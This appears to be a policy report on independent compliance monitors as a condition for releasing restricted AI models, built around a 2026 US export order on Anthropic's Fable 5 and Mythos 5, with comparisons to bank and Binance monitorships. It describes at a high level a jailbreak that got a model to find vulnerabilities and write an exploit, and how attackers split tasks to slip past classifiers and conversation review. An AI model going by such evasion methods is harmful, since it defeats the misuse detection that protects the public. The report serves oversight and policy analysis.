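# Independent compliance monitors as a condition of releasing restricted AI models

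## What a compliance monitor does and what makes a model restricted

A compliance monitor is an outside person or firm that checks, over a set period, whether a company meets specified obligations, and reports the result to an authority. American courts and prosecutors have used monitors since at least the 1980s, mostly for organisations that had already broken the law. Governments could also use monitors to oversee AI developers. A government that worries about a powerful AI model can restrict who may use it, and can lift the restriction if the developer promises to keep finding and stopping people who use the model to do harm. A release condition is an obligation that a developer accepts in exchange for release. A misuse-detection duty is a release condition that requires the developer to find, stop and report harmful use after release. The developer carries out this duty inside its own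 computer systems, on conversations that outsiders do not normally see, so without an outside check the government has only the company's word that it is doing so.

The US government came close to such a bargain in June 2026. The Commerce Department had required a license for the two newest models from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and it lifted that requirement on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic announced the change in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and promised to investigate significant misuse patterns quickly, tell the government about them and let officials test the protections it built in response. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, had already tested the new protections. But Anthropic named no outside body to check in the following months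 that it kept these promises.

### Three parties and four choices

Every monitorship of this kind involves an authority that enforces obligations, a company that owes them, and a monitor who is independent of both. US practice still rests on a Justice Department memorandum, Morford (2008), *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements*. (In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but don't pursue it while the company keeps certain terms.) Morford defines the monitor as an independent third party, not an employee or agent of the company or the government. The company may not use the monitor as its lawyer, and it remains responsible for designing its compliance program, which the monitor evaluates and tries to improve. Another Justice Department memorandum, on civil settlements, counts anyone with this job as a monitor, even if the settlement says "trustee"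 or "auditor".

What does distinguish one monitorship from another is who appoints the monitor, who pays, who receives the reports and who can end the arrangement.

Morford allowed two ways to appoint a monitor. The company could choose a candidate, subject to a government veto, or the government could list at least three acceptable people and let the company pick. The Justice Department's Criminal Division now follows Galeotti (2025), *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, under which the company nominates three to five candidates and marks its favourite, prosecutors interview them, a standing committee votes, and the Deputy Attorney General's office makes the final decision. Neil Getnick, a lawyer who has worked as a monitor, argued in CCR's *Interview with Neil Getnick* (2024) that company nomination produces a "race to the bottom", because the company will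 want to reward whoever is least likely to do the job well. But government appointment can also go wrong, through favours to friends. By Getnick's own account, the department let companies nominate after an embarrassment in which a former Attorney General received a monitorship and ran up huge bills.

The company normally pays the monitor, even where the government appoints and oversees the monitor, an arrangement that the law firm Winston Taylor describes in *Building Trust From Day One* (2026). The company can pay without controlling the budget. The Galeotti memorandum requires a cap on hourly rates, a budget for the whole monitorship and a fresh estimate before each phase, which the Criminal Division must approve before work begins. It also ties the permissible cost to the severity of the crime, the company's profits, and its size and risk. A developer that accepts a release condition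 may have committed no crime, so the severity of the crime would have to be replaced with another measure.

Reports usually go to both the company and the government, and they do not go to the public. Morford says the monitor must be free to speak to the government at his or her discretion, and lists matters that favour reporting to the government alone: a risk to public health or safety, the involvement of senior management, obstruction of justice, a crime that the government could investigate covertly, or some other substantial risk of harm. If the company rejects a recommendation, the government should be told of the rejection and the company's reasons.

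The government mostly decides when a monitorship ends. It can extend the term if the company has fallen short, or end it early if the company shows that circumstances have changed. Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ's monitorship policy six months in* (2025) describes how some companies left their monitorships early after the Criminal Division adopted its new policy in May 2025, while others stayed in theirs. So a monitorship can end because the government's priorities have changed, even if the monitor is wholly independent of the company.

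All of these rules assume that something has already gone wrong. The law professor Veronica Root, in *What Does it Mean to be a Monitor?*, sorted monitorships into four kinds. A court-ordered monitor checks compliance with a court's orders, and an enforcement monitor checks compliance with negotiated terms. A corporate compliance monitor looks for the root cause of misconduct and recommends reforms, and the company accepts the monitor without knowing what those reforms will be. A public relations monitor is brought in by the company itself to restore trust. Lawyers at the firm Orrick replied, in a 2017 post also called *What Does it Mean to Be a Monitor?*, that the list left out proactive or "integrity" monitors, who are appointed as a precaution, without a violation or settlement.

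A monitor for a release condition would start out like Orrick's integrity monitor, because its appointment would not require any wrongdoing. Its work would then depend on how the condition was drafted. If the condition listed specific duties, the work would resemble Root's enforcement monitorship, and a third party could tell fairly clearly whether the developer had complied. If the developer had promised only to "detect misuse", the monitor would first have to decide what counts as adequate detection, and would then be judging the developer by a standard the developer had never agreed to.

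### Auditors, evaluators, regulators and inspectors

Several other kinds of outsider look into companies, and public discussion of AI often runs them together.

| Role | What it does | Where its power comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance monitor | Checks over a set period whether a company keeps specified obligations, and reports to an authority | The agreement or order that contains the obligations |
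| Auditor | Judges a past period, or the position at one date, against a standard | An engagement with the company, which the law sometimes requires |
| Evaluator | Tests a model or reviews a developer's claims about risk | Usually an agreement with the developer |
| Regulator | Enforces rules, demands information and imposes penalties | Statute |
| Resident inspector | Watches the company from inside, as a regulator's employee on site | The regulator's legal powers |

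The auditor is the role hardest to distinguish from a monitor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming that a particular claim is true and evaluation as measuring the properties of a system or organisation. The audits it describes combine both, with deep access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it while users change their habits. They recommend periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated checks in between. An auditor who worked like that would be doing most of a monitor's job, but would report to different people. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and executives, and to regulators only in some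 cases, whereas a monitor by definition reports to an authority.

Evaluators already work inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. This arrangement is far from a monitorship. Under the terms for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. METR published its broad conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A company may have good reasons to keep such material from competitors, and a monitor could accept the same redactions in a public version as long as the authority received the full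 version.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot take back. Gyges is right about authority, because a bank supervisor acts with the regulator's powers, which the bank cannot withdraw. METR's work may still be useful, but it depends on Anthropic's continued consent. The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 doesn't change this. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

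A monitor can substitute for regulatory supervision that is missing or has failed, so a company with a strong regulator may not need one. Galeotti tells prosecutors not to impose a monitor where the company's main regulator can oversee its compliance program well enough, though a record of crime under that regulator's supervision weighs in favor of one.

### How a government restricts a model

A restricted model is one whose release or user base a government has limited, by order or by pressure. The limit can be a list of approved users, a license requirement or a delay.

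Claude Mythos 5, for example, is a model for vetted users. It shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5 but has fewer protections against misuse, and Anthropic released it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organisations that defend critical software. According to Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026), the company was extending the program in June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, which first had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic created this restriction itself, but by the end of the month the government was also involved. Officials approved access for a set of US organisations on June 26, and Anthropic was coordinating with them over the rest.

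A license requirement forbids certain transfers unless the government permits them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the June order covered any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

A government can also get a developer to hold a model back while officials test it, possibly without a formal order. Anthropic has promised designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the model and its protections before broad release. Officials could then ask for more time, though Anthropic did not promise to wait for their approval.

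While restrictions like these are in place, a monitor would have fairly simple things to check, such as a list of users or a release date. Misuse detection matters most once the restrictions end and the public can log in.

### How a developer detects misuse

A model such as Fable 5 runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company operates, so the developer can check requests on the way in and answers on the way out. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests and also uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag or block harmful requests and outputs during the conversation. If a classifier stops a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead. Classifiers can miss dangerous requests or block harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous one gets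 through only if it looks very innocent.

Some harmful requests will still get past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that does this. It may unlock one narrow behaviour or, in the worst case, a whole class of harmful ones, and Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. The second line of defence is to review stored conversations. An attacker can split a job into requests that each look like routine programming, and the pattern may show only when an analyst or another program reads them together.

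This depends on records of customers' conversations with the model. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, and says the policy causes real problems with customers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that the requirement covers both prompts and answers, applies on Anthropic's own platforms and other companies', and overrides agreements under which customers had paid for no retention. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days, a monitor who visits once a quarter can sample only those from about the last third of the quarter.

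Identity checks tell the developer who is behind an account. They range from requiring a payment card to the stricter vetting used for Glasswing. The developer can close an account when it finds misuse, but this achieves little if its identity checks don't stop the same person from opening another. Developers also write threat reports describing the misuse they have found, and Anthropic has promised to give its reports to the government before publishing them. Anthropic has also invited outside researchers to submit possible jailbreaks and is setting up a team to monitor the main submission channels around the clock.

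Outsiders see very little of this. A user sees a refusal or a closed account, and the public sees the reports the company decides to publish, which don't include misuse the company missed.

### Why downloadable weights change the problem

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights and, as Khawam puts it, "lose control" from then on.

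Almost every measure described above depends on the request passing through the developer's systems. When someone runs the weights on a private machine, the developer has no conversations to store and no account to check or close, and the separate classifiers run only if that person installs them. The training that makes the model decline some requests is part of the weights, but a skilled user can train it away. The developer also can't recall the copies if a serious jailbreak turns up a month later. Brundage and colleagues limit their auditing proposal to models with unpublished weights for related reasons, and say that only part of it applies to models with published weights.

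Some oversight of open models is still possible. Evaluators can test a model before its release, and a company that hosts it for paying customers can watch those customers much as Anthropic watches its own. But the original developer could not keep a promise to detect misuse everywhere, and a monitor could only record that fact, so the government's main decision about an open model comes before publication.

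### The choice of cases

Anthropic announced no monitor in June 2026, so its release shows what a developer might promise but gives little evidence of how well an outsider could hold it to the promise. That evidence has to come from older arrangements that share part of the task. Banks under monitors, such as HSBC and TD Bank, have to find criminals among a very large number of ordinary customers, which is the closest another industry comes to misuse detection. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance faced the same problem online. The Chinese telecoms company ZTE came under outside oversight through settlements over export controls, the body of law that the Commerce Department also used on Anthropic. International nuclear inspectors visit sites without first having to prove wrongdoing. Outside assessors examined how Facebook and Twitter handled personal data, an issue that anyone who reads stored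 AI conversations will also face. Of these overseers, the evaluators now inside AI companies know the technology best but have the least authority.

These cases were chosen because they resemble the task, regardless of their outcomes. Most come from US law and follow a violation. They can show how a particular arrangement worked or failed, but they can't be used to calculate how often monitoring succeeds.

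## The 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for eighteen days in June 2026. It acted through three letters from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic. The June 12 letter imposed a license requirement on both models, the June 26 letter exempted some users of Mythos 5, and the June 30 letter withdrew the requirement and recorded Anthropic's commitments. Those commitments are the closest thing in the case to a release condition. Anthropic and the government settled them in under three weeks, while they still disagreed about how serious the original problem was.

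### From a voluntary review to an order

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a way of reviewing powerful models before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text published in the Federal Register, required the agencies to build a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. Participation was voluntary, and one clause barred reading the section as authority for a mandatory license or permit. The administration could hardly have gone further by executive order alone,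 since, as an article in Just Security pointed out, it had invoked no statute that would support compulsory licensing. The review also ended at release, with no provision for developers to look for misuse afterwards.

Anthropic released the two models on June 9, when the agencies still had most of their 60 days left. Multiple sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) said officials had told the company to expect this release to be the order's first test case. Government testers already knew the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's protections. It says none of them had found a universal jailbreak,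 meaning one that opens up a wide range of cyber capabilities.

Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower workaround. By prompting Fable 5, they got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code to exploit the flaw. How much this mattered is still disputed. Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave users of Fable 5 the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially asking Fable 5 to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws, and that the flaws were minor and already known. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Amazon would not discuss what it had told the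 government.

The finding reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Officials spent Friday, June 12, on the phone with Anthropic trying to get the models paused. Lutnick's first letter arrived at 5:21 that evening. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic needed a license to export or re-export either model or to transfer it within the United States, and faced financial and civil penalties for noncompliance. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company switched both models off for everyone that night.

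The Commerce Department sent the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license for specified exports. These letters take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment required for a new rule, and the government does not publish them. Bloomberg obtained this one and printed it four days later. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it cut off foreign nationals everywhere from products that had needed no license the day before.

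Few people in government had to agree to the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, told a House committee in July that the letter had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but they do not have to approve a letter that creates the need for a license.

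### How the government lifted the restriction

Lutnick's letter of June 26 let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quoted Lutnick's finding that appropriate safeguards were in place, and reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns. Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed, and to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

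On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public the next day. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he described the preceding weeks as work with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" fits a licensing system better than the end of an export control, though the executive order had disclaimed such a system four weeks earlier. Some of the restriction also remained after the license requirement ended, since Anthropic still cleared further partners for Mythos 5 with officials.

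### Is using a model an export?

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) examines the two legal grounds for the June 12 letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the act, lets the bureau require a license where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

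Mayer Brown accepted that the risk had some factual basis, given what was publicly known about the models' offensive abilities. But it is odd to use a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to justify a requirement that also covered a Canadian programmer, and the firm knew of no precedent for using the rule that way. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* added that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

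The deeper problem is whether anything had been exported at all. When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, the model runs on a server and only its answer is sent back. The user never receives the model's weights or code. Export law covers sending a controlled item out of the country. It also covers "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The law treats these as exports to that person's home country. The June 12 letter could apply to ordinary customers only if access to a running model counted as one or the other.

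The department's past statements point against this. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown also cited the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the bureau power over remote access, as a sign that the bureau does not yet have it. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since Congress sometimes legislates to settle doubts about existing law.

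One of Commerce's two possible replies relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. If enough access lets a rival copy a model's abilities, access might amount to a release. Harvard Law Review's essay answers this with an analogy from ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code, which people write and read, from object code, which computers run. The process is difficult and inefficient, and the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. It is hard to see why copying a model, which is equally laborious, should be treated more strictly.

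Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, gives the other reply in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use items they already cover, such as tools for cyberattacks. Some of a model's answers might meet this definition, and users do receive those answers. This seems the better argument, but it fits Lutnick's letter badly. The letter restricted two named models and did not mention particular kinds of output or say which controlled items they would help to build. Most of what people ask a chatbot also has nothing to do with cyberattacks, so if the aim was to control outputs, a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous requests from the rest. The company and the government disagreed about whether the filters could do this.

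Rozenshtein considered weights the clearest fit for export controls, so the department could probably have restricted Anthropic's foreign employees who handle them. He warned that doing so might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

Legion LegalTech, an American company building Fable 5 into software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It had lost access to the model because some of its developers work from Canada, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. The government lifted the restriction a week later, and Legion then dropped the case, according to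 Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the firm that represented it. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore did not settle whether the department has this power, and the department can use the same theory on the next developer. A restriction that lasts two or three weeks may well end before a judge can rule on it.

### What Anthropic promised

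Lutnick's letter of June 30 recorded three promises by Anthropic. The company would "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models" and would report "any malicious activity" to the government. It would also cooperate with officials on standards, protocols and the release of its models, including ones it had not yet built. Reuters saw the letter and quoted it in a report that The Jerusalem Post published as *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

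On the same day, Anthropic published four commitments of its own on pre-release access, information sharing, joint research and a common industry standard. They overlap with the promises in the letter, but the wording differs.

| Subject | Lutnick's letter, June 30 | Anthropic's published commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and handling misuse | Detect and address security risks proactively | Investigate and triage significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns quickly |
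| Reporting to the government | Report any malicious activity | Notify "appropriate" officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns; share threat reports before publication; join the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
| Testing by the government | No separate promise in the passage Reuters quoted | Give early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security; share new protections for independent testing |
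| Standards and research | Work on protocols, standards and releases, including those for future models | Work toward a voluntary industry standard; set up joint research teams and provide computing power |

The two versions differ widely on the reporting duty. Lutnick recorded a promise to report *any* malicious activity, which, if taken literally, would cover every phishing email that a user asks Fable 5 to write, however crude. Anthropic published a promise to report *significant* misuse patterns, which leaves the company to decide what is significant. Anthropic could therefore keep its published promise and still break the one Lutnick recorded, so a monitor would need to know which promise counted before reviewing any logs.

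There is a similar gap in what misuse the company has to find. Lutnick's letter required it to be proactive, which suggests searching for misuse that nobody has reported. Anthropic's information-sharing commitment begins when someone identifies a jailbreak or a misuse pattern, and it does not require the company to search a given share of its traffic or catch a given share of the misuse. Elsewhere in its announcement, the company described searching for misuse as part of its general approach to security, but that is a current practice, which it could change.

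Neither text sets a threshold for adequate detection or gives timing more specific than words such as "quickly". The closest thing to a deadline is for the most severe class of jailbreak. Anthropic said it would begin preliminary countermeasures immediately after confirming the severity, but it set no limit on how long confirmation could take. The severity scale was still a draft that Anthropic was preparing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

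No one has the job of checking the promises as a whole. Government testers can meaningfully check new protections, because they can attack a classifier and try to bypass it. They would learn much less about whether Anthropic reviews stored conversations, closes the accounts of people it catches or passes on everything it finds. The evidence of that work is in the company's internal records, which neither text gives an outsider the right to see.

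The promises also have no end date. Since they extend to future models, they could bind Anthropic indefinitely, or they could lapse in practice once the officials who negotiated them leave. An end date would protect both sides, because the company would know when its obligations stopped and the government would have to decide openly whether to renew them. In the quoted passage, Lutnick attached no penalty for breaking the promises, and what the department could do if Anthropic broke one is a separate legal question.

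Such gaps are understandable in an agreement reached this fast. Rozenshtein said in mid-June that Anthropic had obvious reasons to want a quick settlement, and that the government risked shaking confidence in the American AI industry if a ban dragged on. Vague terms are easier to agree on, but they make it harder to decide later whether the company has done what it said it would.

### The new classifier

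As part of the settlement, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, according to the company, the model might give some information, but too little to help an attacker.

This detection rate covers a single known technique, so even if it is accurate, it is little evidence of how well the classifier detects misuse in general. It doesn't measure how often the classifier would catch a different jailbreak, or the same one in a disguised form. Anthropic did not publish how many attempts it had tried or how much it had varied them. An attacker who reads that the company has blocked one method will look for another.

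It may not even show much about the danger from this technique, because blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If those tests were sound, a blocked user could get much the same help from the older model. The classifier dealt with the government's complaint, but by Anthropic's account the behaviour in question was never very dangerous.

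A detection rate also means little without the false-positive rate, the share of harmless use that a system wrongly flags, because a classifier that blocked every request would score 100%. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. The settlement therefore made work harder for programmers, including security professionals who defend software. Users had already complained before the order that the protections were too broad, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with a much larger safety margin than any earlier model.

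Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who had tested both the old and new protections, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is the company's paraphrase of the testers' view, and it doesn't distinguish between the two versions. If the testers also considered the old protections strong, their view is hard to reconcile with the government's justification for the order, which was that those protections were weak. Kessler told Congress that the center handles the department's risk assessments and that the government assesses frontier models independently, but he did not describe what it had found in this case.

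The split between the two offices makes such questions harder to answer. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* pointed out that the center evaluates models but cannot restrict them, a power held by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is not primarily an evaluator. The June letters came from the bureau, and the public has heard the center's opinion only through the restricted company. An independent monitor required to report to both offices would at least have given the evidence to the one making the decision.

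### Two accounts of the motive

The administration says Anthropic would not take a security problem seriously. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a severe jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another official complained to Fox Business of "recklessness" and said the company had claimed that its chief executive was unreachable at a wellness retreat.

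Sources close to Anthropic denied nearly all of this. They said that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the first call contained no technical details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. They also said the company had never refused to fix a problem. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic could have been willing to fix a flaw once it had seen the evidence but unwilling to withdraw a product based only on a phone call, and an official in a hurry might well have described that as a refusal.

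Critics suspected that the government was using the order to pressure a company it was already fighting. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a quarrel over the use of its technology in domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and the two were in court over it. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the administration called the export order a national security measure unrelated to those disputes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that claim harder to believe by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government planned no similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the existing feud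 made it hard to tell whether the order was a safety decision or an attempt to crush a disliked company.

The outcome gives some support to the administration's position. A government that wanted to punish Anthropic would have had little reason to relent after eighteen days and one new classifier, and none of the promises Reuters quoted concerns surveillance or weapons. But the agreement went beyond the original complaint about one jailbreak in Fable 5, since it also committed Anthropic to working with the government on the release of future models. The wording of that commitment could be read as sensible preparation for the next problem or as leverage for the government to use later.

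Officials were also inconsistent about what Anthropic had to do. One told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could end the standoff. Another told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps for a few weeks, which Anthropic could do nothing about. If officials had written down on June 12 the condition for lifting the order, outsiders could have compared it with the reason for lifting it on June 30, and would have had better evidence in the argument about motive.

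### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI was soon affected too. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it was limiting the release at the government's request, after showing officials what the models could do. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and objected to "the government picking the customers", though he thought extensive safety testing was not a bad idea. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch.

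The administration also held back a model from OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, which weakens the theory that it was only retaliating against Anthropic. But it made a request of OpenAI, whereas it had given Anthropic an order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that OpenAI could hardly have treated the request as optional two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank, a persistent critic of the administration, still conceded that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its main complaint was that no president should hold this power alone and in secret. The Foundation for American Innovation, which sits elsewhere on the political spectrum, also concluded in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that a nominally voluntary program had become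 a system of advance approval.

Kessler came close to confirming this. When a congressman asked in July whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A developer that hears this warning will probably cooperate, but it may also make promises that it considers unwise or unworkable, and a monitor would then be enforcing promises made under threat.

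The agencies finished their framework for voluntary review by the August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. By September, a coalition from both left and right was asking for it to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the large companies had read the rules, but that the preview had largely left out developers of open-source models. A small developer could therefore be judged by rules it had not seen, even though its biggest competitors had read them.

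The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether participating developers may still share their models with foreign governments. The executive order had asked only for a review before release, so the framework may not require anyone to detect misuse afterwards. If it does, a monitor could not check compliance in public, because the public does not know the terms.

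## Monitors inside HSBC, TD Bank and Binance

American banks have had to detect misuse of their services for decades. The Bank Secrecy Act requires them to keep an anti-money-laundering program, watch their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the government. Anthropic took on a similar job in June 2026, and in both cases misuse can be disguised. A launderer, for example, may break a large sum into payments that each look ordinary. HSBC, TD Bank and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance all did this job so badly that they faced criminal charges and had to accept outside monitors.

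Statutes and regulations already define what a bank must do, so its monitor has a standard to judge it by even where the settlement is vague. A monitor at an AI company would lack that advantage.

### Suspicious activity reports

A suspicious activity report is a confidential notice that a financial company sends to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, when it suspects that a transaction involves crime. The company doesn't need proof to file one. Investigators use the reports as leads.

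By the time Binance settled with the US government in November 2023, it had never filed a suspicious activity report. FinCEN's *Consent Order* (2023), the bureau's part of the settlement, describes hundreds of thousands of potentially suspicious transactions, some involving ransomware, sanctioned entities or child abuse material. Staff had noticed some of this. When money from Hydra, a huge Russian darknet market, reached a high-value customer, an employee suggested that the customer could "come back with a new account" because the current one was "tainted". After thieves moved stolen bitcoin through the exchange, a senior manager called the activity "a type of standard money laundering" and saw no point in doing more about the accounts.

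Binance's worse failures came after staff had recognised dirty money, when senior managers told them not to file reports and customers kept their access. A monitor who tested only whether staff could recognise dirty money might have been satisfied. An AI developer could fail in the same way if its classifiers correctly flagged an account but its sales team kept it open.

A company can also report too much. FinCEN can penalise a company for each report it willfully withholds. The maximum penalty is the value of the transaction, but no less than $67,544 and no more than $270,180. A company that reports an innocent customer faces no comparable penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that a report costs $200 in staff time and an analyst estimates a 1% chance of a $67,544 penalty for not filing it. The expected penalty is about $675, so the analyst files even if the report is unlikely to be useful.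 This is usually called defensive over-reporting. Each unnecessary report makes the useful ones harder to find. Outsiders can't easily tell how many of a bank's reports are defensive, because the reports are confidential.

The settlement pushed Binance further in this direction. An outside consultant had to re-examine transactions from 2018 to 2022, and Binance had to file a report whenever the consultant, the monitor or FinCEN recommended one. Nobody was responsible for weeding out weak reports. That was a reasonable choice, because Binance had gone years without reporting. But an AI developer required to report "any malicious activity", the phrase in Lutnick's letter, would face the same pressure from its first day.

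### From settlement to certification

A Justice Department monitorship starts with a settlement, either a guilty plea, as at TD Bank and Binance, or a deferred prosecution agreement, as at HSBC. Under Galeotti's rules, the agreement must describe the monitor's qualifications, responsibilities and term, and how the parties will choose or replace the monitor. The later stages are easiest to follow in FinCEN's order for Binance, which sets a deadline for nearly every one. FinCEN's monitor also checks the relevant terms of Binance's plea agreement with the Justice Department, so the two procedures overlap.

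Binance had 30 days to nominate at least three candidates and rank its top three. FinCEN picked from the list, and could look for applicants itself if it thought Binance was nominating in bad faith. FinCEN hoped to finish the selection within 60 days, but Binance announced its monitors in May 2024, almost six months after the settlement (Keely, 2024, *Binance Says Sullivan & Cromwell, FRA To Serve As Monitors*). Bloomberg Law's *Corporate Monitorships Delayed as Justice Department Vets Picks* describes similar delays at the Justice Department, where a company has to find and vet new candidates each time officials reject its picks. In that article, Hui Chen, a former compliance consultant to the department, warned that a monitor who arrives late has no say in the company's basic strategy. The delay at Binance also left less time for the consultant's report on the old transactions, which FinCEN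 had required by May 2025.

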